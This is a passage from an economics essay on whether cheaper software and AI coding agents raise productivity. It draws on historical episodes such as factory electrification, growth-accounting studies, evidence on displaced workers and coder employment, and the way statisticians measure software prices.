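Economists also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from the business cycle. Robert Gordon attributed much of it to the cycle, since output per hour tends to rise in a boom, and argued that computer production explained the rest. After the government revised its data, he estimated that the underlying trend had risen by about 0.5 percentage points, with 0.3 of that from computer makers and 0.2 from the rest of the economy.

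The early internet added little to economic output. Oliner and Sichel started from a generous estimate of $135 billion for online sales in 1999 and assumed, from a comparison of book and CD prices, that selling online used 10 percent fewer resources. The saving came to about $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output, spread over several years. The same method, multiplying a saving by the share of the economy it applies to, also gives small estimates for coding tools.

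Productivity growth slowed again after about 2004. Looking back at the revival, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh concluded that information technology had become less important since the dot-com crash of 2000, but they still expected private-sector productivity to grow by about 2.4 percent a year over the next decade. Actual growth was much slower. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) report in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that productivity in nonfarm business grew by 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017.

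Yet computing kept getting cheaper. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare a $349 graphics processor from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does about fifty times as many calculations a second. The cost of a given amount of calculation fell by about 98 percent. Falling prices were evidently not enough to keep productivity growing fast.

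### Forty years of electric motors

Many economists who expected computers to eventually raise productivity were thinking of electricity. Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983). By 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors supplied 78 percent. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that computers might be following the same slow course.

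*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that the gains came late. Total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. TFP grew faster in that decade than in the one before in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had built them for steam. A steam-powered factory used heavy overhead shafts and belts to carry power to the machines. Many owners first used electricity in a "group drive", in which one motor turned a section of shafting for several machines. This saved some fuel but did not change the building or the order of work. The larger gains came with the "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Owners no longer needed the shafts or the strong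 walls that held them up, so they could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

A factory owner whose old plant still worked well enough had little reason to replace it for these advantages. Power from central stations also remained expensive until the First World War, when its real price fell substantially. Most of the rebuilding happened in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

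David and Wright argue that the surge came from electrified factories and a change in the labor market together. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress restricted it afterwards. Industrial wages in the 1920s were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. On their account, the figures for the 1920s combine both effects, so they can't be used on their own to measure the effect of cheap electricity.

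Comparing individual factories gives better evidence of cause and effect, but the factories that electrified may already have been more productive. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, addresses this problem in the textile industry by following the same factories over time, which removes each factory's lasting advantages from the comparison. It finds large gains. Many owners still did not electrify, and the study cites a lack of finance and infrastructure as reasons.

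The comparison with electricity makes a long delay before productivity rises believable. It does not show that every delay ends in a surge, because a technology that never raises productivity would look the same in the meantime. The revival of the 1990s was also narrower than that of the 1920s, and it lasted only about ten years. Productivity growth sped up in nearly all of manufacturing in the 1920s, while Jorgenson and Stiroh's evidence suggests that the gains of the 1990s came largely from the makers of the new equipment.

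A firm's way of working is the software equivalent of the old factory. If a bank uses a coding agent to update its loan-approval program but still sends every application through the same three departments, it has done something like replacing a steam engine with one large motor. Reorganising the departments may be worth more than the cheaper program, but may take years.

### Growth from cheaper equipment

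Growth accounting can show that firms acquired more capital but not why they did. Oliner and Sichel call their own framework superficial in this sense. If software capital grows by 13 percent, the method gives the same result whether software became cheaper or firms decided to spend more on it.

*Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) presents a model that separates general technical progress, which raises the output of all workers and machines, from progress that makes new equipment better or cheaper, which reaches the rest of the economy only when firms invest. In the model, firms buy more equipment because it gets cheaper, so the resulting output counts as a gain from technology rather than from saving.

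In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose equipment earns 15 percent of all income and its price falls 4 percent a year relative to other goods. Firms that keep spending the same share of their income on equipment buy 4 percent more of it each year, which adds 0.15 × 4, or 0.6 percentage points, to annual growth. Further investment raises this to about 0.9 points in the long run, as it does with a gain in TFP.

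Greenwood and colleagues concluded that progress in equipment accounts for most US growth since the Second World War. But under the same approach with later data, general progress accounts for nearly all growth from 1950 to the mid-1970s, and progress in equipment for about three-quarters of growth since the 1980s.

This seems to conflict with *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar US Economic Growth* (Jorgenson, 2015), which finds that growth in capital and labour explains by far the largest part of US growth, and productivity gains a much smaller part. The disagreement is mostly about labels. When a firm buys a second computer because computers have halved in price, Jorgenson counts the result as growth in capital, while Greenwood and colleagues count it as technical progress in computer making. Greenwood and colleagues' approach is more useful for understanding what cheaper capital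 does, but it depends on their model of how firms respond to prices.

Their result is also about machines, because US statisticians did not count most software as investment until 1999, two years after the paper appeared. The result is evidence that cheap capital goods can raise output a great deal, but it is only indirect evidence about software.

### Half of recent productivity growth

The largest estimate for software itself comes from Bontadini and colleagues, at Imperial College London and universities in Rome and Washington. They find that making and using software accounted for half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. They divide the economy into an "upstream" part that produces commercial knowledge, such as software and research, and a "downstream" part that uses it to produce everything else. They then apply the two steps of growth accounting.

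| Contribution of software, 2017–24 | Share of business outside farming | Growth per year | Points of labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making software | About 6% of output | TFP: 5.6% | 0.37 |
| Using software | About 7% of income | Software capital per hour: nearly 10% | 0.67 |
| Both | – | – | 1.0, out of 2.0 |

In 2012–17, software contributed 0.4 points of the 0.8 points of productivity growth. Its contribution then rose by 0.6 points, which was also half of the 1.2-point rise in productivity growth.

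Bontadini and colleagues define software more broadly than the national accounts do. They include research and development on software, which they estimate made up 45 percent of all US business research in 2022. This research provides about half of the contribution from use, so the programs that BEA counts as software investment supply only about a third of a point. Roughly a third of the contribution from use arises inside the software industries, and the available statistics for those industries combine software with newspapers, data storage and web publishing.

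The 50 percent is an accounting result. It does not mean that productivity would have grown half as fast if software had stopped improving, because firms would have spent the money on something else. It also depends on the assumption that software earned a normal return. Causation could also run partly the other way, since firms growing fast for other reasons can afford more software.

Bontadini and colleagues also argue that AI is already visible in these figures, because growth accelerated after 2017, the year in which Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. This argument is much weaker than the accounting. Few firms used such models for most of the period, and coding agents came later still. The pandemic also makes any trend between 2017 and 2024 hard to interpret. Bontadini and colleagues say that further research is needed to determine definitively whether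 advances in AI caused the acceleration.

Software added less to productivity growth in Europe than in the US, even though European firms could buy most of the same programs. In 2015–19, it contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year in ten EU countries and 0.47 points in the US, on a narrower definition that excludes software research for the US. Software's share of income was fairly similar, but American firms increased their software capital faster, and American software producers had faster TFP growth.

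Bontadini and colleagues have a simpler explanation than David for why earlier technologies took so long to raise productivity. A new technology starts as a tiny share of the economy, so even large improvements in it add little to total growth. Steam engines added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and about 0.29 between 1830 and 1860. Steam engine production took roughly a century to reach 4 percent of GDP. Software is already about that large in some economies, so improvements in it affect total growth sooner. This removes one cause of delay, though firms still have to reorganise.

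### Automation pays off after the switch

Jones and Tonetti used the same model to calculate the small gains from unlimited software and to account for US growth since 1950. They attribute most of that growth to automation.

In the model, production is a set of tasks, and a firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk can process an invoice for $2 and a program can do it for $3. The program's cost falls each year until it also reaches $2, and the firm switches. The switch itself saves nothing because the two costs are equal. If the program costs $1 five years later, the firm is saving half, all of it from improvements since the switch. Gradual automation in the model therefore adds nothing to TFP at the moment it happens, but it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast.

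Jones and Tonetti then write TFP growth as

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share × (growth in machines' productivity − growth in people's productivity)

The baseline consists of people getting better at their tasks plus any general progress. For US private business since 1950, they find that the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. Capital's share averaged 0.35, and −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 gives about the 1.2 percent that TFP actually grew by. The surprising part is that people hardly improved at all. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a college graduate today, without a computer, would be much better at writing an essay than one in 1950, and doubt it. (Their figures already allow for more people going to college.)

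To measure automation's contribution, they imagine an economy in which machines improve as fast as they did in reality but take over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of later TFP growth disappears. No task can fully replace another in their model, so improving the machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little. Capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023, and the weight of machines in the formula falls with it. If automation instead stops in 1987, later TFP growth falls by at least half in retail and in the software industry, and by a fifth in computer manufacturing.

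These numbers depend on how fast automation happened, which no official statistics measure. Jones and Tonetti asked a language model, OpenAI's Deep Research, to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines had taken over in each decade. The model estimated that about a third of tasks in private business were automated in 1950, and that roughly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks have been automated each year since. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see whether the results are consistent.

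Jones and Tonetti tested their results under other assumptions. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation still removes at least 57 percent of TFP growth. At 0.5, it removes 134 percent, meaning TFP would have fallen. But if automation was only half as fast as the language model estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the upper limit for baseline growth rises to 1.1 percent, nearly all of actual growth. Jones and Tonetti don't report the lost growth for this case, but their formula implies a minimum loss of only a few percent. The true loss could be much larger, but the method would no longer show that automation mattered.

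The 87 percent figure is therefore fragile, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Cheaper software is likely to matter more when the price falls far enough for a program to take over a task that a clerk does today. That adds a task to the list of automated ones, and the firm gains from every later improvement. A lower price for programs that firms already run resembles the frozen economy, where machines improve but do the same tasks.

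### Large contributions from a small share

A contribution of one percentage point a year looks far too large for something that makes up 3 percent of GDP, given that coding tools saved 0.2 to 0.6 percent of GDP in total. Part of the difference arises because the shares of 6 and 7 percent in the recent estimate include software research and are shares of the nonfarm business sector, which is smaller than the whole economy.

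Growth accounting also measures software's whole contribution to output rather than the saving from a lower price. Suppose a firm pays $1,000 for a program that raises its output by $250 a year for five years. The accounts credit software with $250 each year, or $1,250 in all, although the firm is only $250 better off after paying for the program. If the price then falls by 19 percent, to $810, the firm gains another $190. That $190 is the effect of cheaper software, but historical studies of software's contribution mostly report amounts like the $1,250.

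GDP also includes a business program twice over its life, once as investment when somebody makes it and again through whatever it helps to produce. Bontadini and colleagues have a formula for the long-run effect when software producers become more efficient than the rest of the economy:

rise in output per hour = efficiency gain × (software's share of output + software's share of income ÷ labour's share of income)

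The formula uses logarithms, so a 19 percent cost saving counts as an efficiency gain of about 21 percent. With both software shares at 3 percent and a labour share of 65 percent, this raises output per hour by about 1.6 percent. Around 0.6 points is the additional software itself, and the rest is what firms produce with it and with the further investment it leads to. A 6 percent saving raises output per hour by about 0.5 percent. These figures assume that firms keep spending the same fraction of their income on software as it gets cheaper, and the full effect takes years to arrive.

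The remaining difference is that productivity gains in the software industries have repeated year after year, with TFP growing by 5.6 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. At that pace, a 6 percent saving equals about one year of ordinary progress, and a 19 percent saving equals just under four. In Jones and Tonetti's data, TFP in the publishing industries, which include software, grew by only 1.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. At that rate, the same savings equal between three and twelve years of progress.

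According to Baily and colleagues, most innovations raise growth only while people are adopting them. The effect lasts if the technology keeps improving and leads to other inventions. They think generative AI is probably a technology of this second kind, but describe the evidence as suggestive and its effect on labour productivity as still uncertain. To raise growth for a decade, coding tools would have to keep cutting the cost of finished software every year, and faster than software producers were already cutting it without them.

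## What happens to the workers who are released

When a program takes over a clerk's tasks, the clerk needs other work, as do any programmers coding agents replace. The fourth premise is that these people go on to produce something else of value.

*Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, makes the optimistic case. Self-service elevators eliminated tens of thousands of operators' jobs and freed those workers to produce other things. If machines did half of all legal work, legal services would get cheaper, clients would spend the savings on restaurant meals or fishing boats, and that spending would create jobs for the people who used to do the legal work. ITIF even argues that replacing a worker raises GDP more than giving her an AI assistant, because all of her time becomes available for another job. This argument gives a reason to expect new jobs somewhere,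 but little indication of how long people wait for them or how much they produce and earn in them.

### Displacement and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu, who made the 0.7 percent forecast for AI, and Pascual Restrepo give a more precise account in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks that firms give to people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, labour's share of income falls (the displacement effect). If the machine is also cheaper, output grows and so does the demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which restores some of labour's share (the reinstatement effect).

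Total wages equal total output times labour's share of it, so an example can show all three effects. An economy produces 100,000 a year and pays 60 percent of it in wages. Machines then take over tasks worth 2 percent of output. The table assumes that the elasticity of substitution is one and that everyone who loses a task finds other work.

| Case | Total output | Labour's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
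| Before | 100,000 | 60% | 60,000 |
| Machines cost the same as the workers | 100,000 | 58% | 58,000 (−3.3%) |
| Machines are 10% cheaper | 100,211 | 58% | 58,122 (−3.1%) |
| Machines are 90% cheaper | 104,713 | 58% | 60,733 (+1.2%) |
| Machines are 10% cheaper, and people get new tasks worth 2% of output | 100,211 | 60% | 60,127 (+0.2%) |

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. These machines displace as many workers as excellent ones do, but save so little money that they create hardly any new demand for labour. A supermarket's self-checkout may be an example, since the customer does the scanning instead of the cashier. Mediocre machines are therefore a greater threat to wages than excellent ones, although people usually fear the opposite.

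In the US, new tasks used to make up for the tasks workers lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent. They inferred these rates from changes in labour's share of income within industries and did not count tasks, so anything else that changed labour's share could have affected the results.

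In an interview for Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019), Acemoglu gave as an example of the earlier pattern the assembly line, which created work for machinists, engineers and financiers as well as for the people on the line. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI* that the balance between automation and new tasks is partly a choice, and that AI developers are choosing too much automation.

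### How good does the next job have to be?

Output rises in every row of the table where machines save money, even when wages fall, assuming that everyone finds equally productive work. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $40,000 a year with a program that costs $36,000 a year to provide. The firm saves $4,000. The people and equipment behind the program could have produced $36,000 worth of something else, so the economy gains only if the clerk produces more than $36,000 a year in her next job. If she produces $30,000, total output falls by $6,000. If the program had cost $4,000, the same move would have raised output by $26,000.

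The same reasoning gives a threshold for coding tools. At the company described earlier, the tools cost $856 per developer a month, and a developer is assumed to cost $15,000 a month. Suppose the tools help developers finish 12 percent more software, the upper limit for company teams, and the firm wants no more software than before. The firm spends about $7,100 a month on tools for each developer it no longer needs (856 ÷ 0.12). Total output rises if the released developer produces more than that elsewhere, which is a little under half of what she cost before. If the tools raise output by 30 percent, as they do for GitHub releases, the threshold falls to about $2,900 a month, or 19 percent of her previous cost.

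Most displaced workers probably clear these thresholds. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, collects figures on how people who lose their jobs normally fare. In the 2010s, 22 percent of unemployed Americans found a job each month, which implies an average search of about four and a half months. Displaced workers who found new jobs took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, with the largest losses among those who changed occupation. Someone who is out of work for four and a half months and then earns 15 percent less makes about 53 percent of her old pay in the first year and 85 percent in later years.

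If pay is a fair guide to what people produce, the fourth premise usually holds for output. It holds only narrowly in the first year if the tools are as weak as they appear in the company data. The released worker is clearly worse off. These figures are averages from normal times and leave out people who give up looking for work.

### More weavers, then fewer

Displaced workers do not always have to leave their industry. According to the economic historian James Bessen, American weavers' hourly output of coarse cotton cloth rose about 50-fold in the nineteenth century. The number of weavers still quadrupled between 1830 and 1900.

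Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains the rise and fall of textile employment by changes in demand as cloth got cheaper. When cloth was expensive, most people owned very few clothes, and each fall in price brought in many new buyers and uses. The elasticity of demand was above one, so sales grew faster than output per worker and employment rose. By the middle of the twentieth century people had full wardrobes, and cheaper cloth no longer led them to buy much more, so employment fell as productivity kept rising. The US industry that wove broad cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, so satisfied demand does not account for the whole decline. Steel followed a similar course, falling from over 500,000 production workers to about 100,000.

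Bessen's account makes it risky to use a constant elasticity of demand, as the earlier calculations for software did. Demand for software may be elastic today and inelastic in twenty years, in which case the number of programmers would grow and then shrink. Total output could rise throughout, as it did while weavers were losing their jobs.

Britain's cotton workers fared worse. Employment in the industry doubled from 168,000 in 1788 to 336,000 in 1820, and the number of handloom weavers peaked at 240,000, according to a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson (2024). Spinning machines had created work for these weavers by making yarn cheap, but power looms later eliminated it, which shows that the work one machine creates can be lost to another. For decades, wages did not rise even though productivity did.

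### Programmers since the 1950s

Programmers have repeatedly automated parts of their own work. Early programmers wrote out each instruction in a form close to the machine's own code. Compilers, programs that translate a more readable language into those instructions, took over much of this work. John Backus and his colleagues at IBM, who introduced the FORTRAN compiler in 1957, described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours, using 47 statements that the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer estimated that coding it by hand would have taken three days.

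Packaged software saved labour in another way, by letting thousands of firms buy the same accounting program instead of each paying someone to write one.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) points out that the number of US programmers grew from almost none around 1950 to millions today. Employment shares in *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) imply that the US had about 2.2 million software developers in 2022 and another 455,000 people with the job title of computer programmer.

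This looks like the elastic part of Bessen's curve, but we cannot tell from the history how much of the growth came from cheaper programming and how much from cheaper computers, the internet and smartphones. Weavers are a clearer example because the number of uses for cloth did not grow in a comparable way.

The kind of work changed too. BLS began tracking programmers separately from software engineers more than two decades ago. Roughly, programmers turn a specification into code, while engineers also decide what to build and see it through to delivery. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of programmer jobs has been shrinking and that these jobs pay much less, while the number of engineer jobs has grown. Total employment in an industry can therefore stay steady even as some of its workers are displaced.

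After cash machines spread, the number of US bank tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. Crane and Soto calculate that it would have grown much larger if banks had kept tellers at the same share of their staff. Cash machines replaced tellers within each branch, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and changes in regulation helped banks open more branches.

### Losses in one place, gains in another

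Industrial robots provide more recent evidence, and two well-known studies of them seem to disagree. *Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It found that greater use of robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. It found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

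*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local labour markets in the US between 1990 and 2007. It estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

The two results cover different places, and Acemoglu and Restrepo compare local areas while Graetz and Michaels compare industries. A factory town may lose jobs while shoppers and firms elsewhere benefit from cheaper cars, and a comparison of towns captures the loss more readily than the benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for this with a model of trade between areas, so their national figure depends on that model. A comparison of industries cannot show whether a welder who leaves manufacturing ever works again. Graetz and Michaels therefore have the stronger evidence on output, while Acemoglu and Restrepo have the stronger evidence on what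 happens to people near the robots.

In *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?* (2018), David Autor and Anna Salomons tried to count job losses and gains together, using data on 28 industries in 18 countries since 1970. When an industry's total factor productivity rose, it employed fewer people. But the industries that bought its products employed more, and higher incomes raised demand throughout the economy. These gains more than offset the lost jobs. Labour's share of income, however, fell in the industry where productivity rose, and gains elsewhere did not make up for it. The study measured automation by productivity growth of all kinds, much of which has nothing to do with machines replacing people.

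*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with earlier forms of AI, based on how exposed individual tasks were to AI between 2010 and 2023. Demand for labour fell in the more exposed tasks, but firms that used AI also grew and hired more people for other work, so the overall effect on employment was modest.

### Slower growth in coding jobs

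The evidence on coding agents is recent and mostly from the US. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, used the government's monthly household survey up to January 2026. They defined "coders" by how important programming is in their occupation. This broad group of about 5.8 million people also includes database administrators and some scientists.

The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. Some of the slowdown could reflect trouble in the industries that employ coders. Employment at software publishers, for example, grew by 8.8 percent a year before the pandemic but has been almost flat since ChatGPT's release. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's staff. Relative to that benchmark, coder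 employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before.

Over three years, this comes to roughly 500,000 missing coding jobs. Crane and Soto warn that AI has not necessarily eliminated that many jobs from the economy, since many of the people who would have held them will have found other work, including management jobs that now involve coding.

AI may also not have caused the whole slowdown. Before ChatGPT, the number of coders was already falling by about 1 percent a year relative to other staff in their industries. A statistical test dated the change to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, although the gap mostly opened in mid-2024. A change in US tax law also made software development more expensive from 2022. When Crane and Soto made the group of occupations they counted as coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of their estimates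 were no longer statistically significant. They found no break in coders' average wages.

### Fewer jobs for the young

Most of the displacement so far may be among people who have just left college. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from ADP, a payroll processing company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The first version of the study found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20 percent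 by July 2025, according to the newsletter writer Sivan.

The gap comes from less hiring, since young people in jobs exposed to AI did not become more likely to leave or lose them. It is largest where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown in jobs where AI mainly assists them.

Other researchers have proposed different causes. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet point to the rise in interest rates in 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, also tend to be least exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online profiles and job postings, but Brynjolfsson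 and his co-authors could not reproduce this result with payroll data.

Two other objections are harder to answer. The first is that occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, and comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. That correction is right if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but it removes part of the real effect if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach. The second is that the gap for 2022–24 was only 2 points in a national Census Bureau survey, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where most software jobs are, and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration.

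Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the decline but do not claim that AI caused it. The decline has continued for more than three years after exposed jobs returned to their pre-pandemic position, so a temporary boom and bust does not fully explain it. AI is probably part of the cause, especially in office work, but how much of the 19 percent it explains is unknown.

The payroll data also offer a rough test of the fourth premise. Falling employment in exposed occupations reduced total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations offset about two-thirds of that, leaving the total about 2 percent lower. Young people as a group have therefore mostly found other work, though the data do not show whether the same people changed occupations or how productive they are in their new jobs.

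### Do deciding and delivering still need people?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't expect AI to replace software engineers en masse. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. They argue that AI has already compressed the building stage, so even instant and perfect coding would now change little. When AI can make a certain decision well, every competitor can use it, and people move on to harder decisions. People remain responsible for the product because customers and the law require it.

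They make a strong case against current claims of AI-driven layoffs, having found another explanation for every claim they examined. The payments company Block credited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York asks companies that file mass layoff notices whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. However, companies may be underreporting, and layoff notices don't cover jobs that firms never filled, which is a serious limitation when the effect on young workers comes from hiring. Chen and Stratton provide better evidence, finding that firms with coding agents did not clearly shrink their engineering staff.

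Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use. Cutting staff before the software works is worse for output than so-so automation, because the firm loses what those people produced and no machine replaces it.

The forecast in the title of their essay is harder to support. Software may always need people to decide and deliver, but it may need fewer of them. In studies they cite, developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. If AI reduced that to zero and nothing else changed, each developer could produce between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much software. Employment would then fall unless demand grew as much. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it will, because software is "highly 'price elastic'". They support this with history and examples such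 as the software in modern cars, but do not measure the elasticity.

Even if demand for software didn't grow, the number of released coders would be small compared with normal movement between jobs. If each of the 5.8 million US coders finished 12 percent more software, firms could produce the same amount with about 620,000 fewer coders. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, roughly 1.4 million unemployed Americans find work in a normal month. The economy could absorb the released coders over a few years, although their skills might be worth less in the jobs available.

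### Higher output with higher unemployment

Far more people would need new work if AI took over a large share of office jobs. Korinek and colleagues model this possibility up to 2030. They describe three scenarios, attach no probabilities to them, and compare each with an economy without AI. Their publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and so has an interest in how people see AI's effects on jobs.

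The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves and how many new tasks appear. The modest scenario has one new task for every two that AI automates, the substantial scenario has one for every four, and the extreme scenario has none. "Cognitive" workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
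|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
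| Total capital income, compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Output and unemployment rise together because AI does the work that the unemployed used to do, and does it more cheaply. In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues also vary how quickly cognitive wages adjust, to show how much output the economy loses when people are slow to find new work. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust at once, overall unemployment is 3.1 percent and GDP is 36.6 percent higher than without AI, but cognitive wages are 42 percent lower. If wages hardly adjust, unemployment is 15.2 percent and GDP is still 29.2 percent higher. In this model, then, most of the gain in output remains even if the fourth premise fails for more than a tenth of the workforce.

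That result is probably too optimistic. The model leaves out the fall in spending when many people lose their incomes, which could cost other workers their jobs. It also assumes that an office worker who moves to another kind of job immediately earns as much as everyone else there. There is little experience of such moves on a large scale. In the CPS, the same household survey that Crane and Soto used, only 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who found work took jobs outside the cognitive occupations.

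In the extreme scenario, output grows but total labour income is almost the same as without AI, because construction workers, electricians and others outside the cognitive occupations gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Nearly all the additional output goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off, but the model has no mechanism that would bring it about. Gains and losses have already split this way on a small scale in the market for stock images, where total sales rose while many artists who did not use AI left.

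So-so automation makes it much harder to compensate workers. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's modest savings with the extreme scenario's high rate of automation and lack of new tasks, and assume that the supply of capital responds slowly. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labour income is lower by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its old level would take 84 percent of the gain in output.

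## Whether the statistics would show the gain

Those scenarios are forecasts. Economists will check them against the national accounts, and the fifth premise is that the accounts record the gain from cheaper software. Some gains are easy to record. If a bakery buys better ordering software and sells more bread, GDP includes the extra bread, even if statisticians measure the software badly. The output of software itself is harder to record, because measuring it requires price indexes that are hard to build. Benefits that nobody pays for are also hard to record.

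### How statisticians measure software prices

A price index should compare the price of the same product at two dates. For packaged software, BEA starts from a BLS index of what publishers charge. New versions make the comparison difficult because they often cost more and do more. *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* (Fleming 2024) explains that for a major new version, BLS asks the publisher what the improvements cost to develop and divides that by the number of copies sold.

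Suppose a publisher spends $10 million on new features, sells a million copies and raises its price from $100 to $110. The features cost $10 a copy, so BLS treats the whole increase as payment for a better product and records no price change. If a coding agent halves the cost of developing the same features and the publisher still charges $110, BLS allows only $5 for them and records a 5 percent price rise, although buyers get the same product. BEA lowers the BLS index by about 3.2 percent a year to account for quality improvements, but it based that correction on differences between indexes from before coding agents existed.

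Own-account software never has a selling price. Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, describe how BEA, where they both work, has dealt with this. At first the index simply followed programmers' pay and other costs. In 2003 BEA gave packaged software prices a weight of 25 percent and costs the other 75 percent. In 2018 it began to subtract an allowance for programmers' rising productivity, which averages 0.8 percentage points a year from 2007 onwards. With the 2003 weights, the calculation is

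change in own-account price = 0.25 × change in packaged price + 0.75 × (change in costs − productivity allowance)

If packaged prices fall by 2 percent and programmers' pay and other costs rise by 3 percent, the index rises by about 1.2 percent. The allowance is based mostly on productivity growth across US business, and partly on BEA research on software projects. Strassner and Wasshausen call it imprecise and conservative. If coding agents doubled what programmers could do in a year, the index would reflect almost none of the gain.

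According to FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, the price of own-account software fell by only 19 percent between 1985 and 2024, while the price of packaged software fell by 88 percent. Part of this gap is real, because publishers sell many more copies of each program than they used to. The two indexes have also fallen by similar amounts since 2017. But it is hard to believe that four decades of better programming languages and tools made a program only a fifth cheaper to write.

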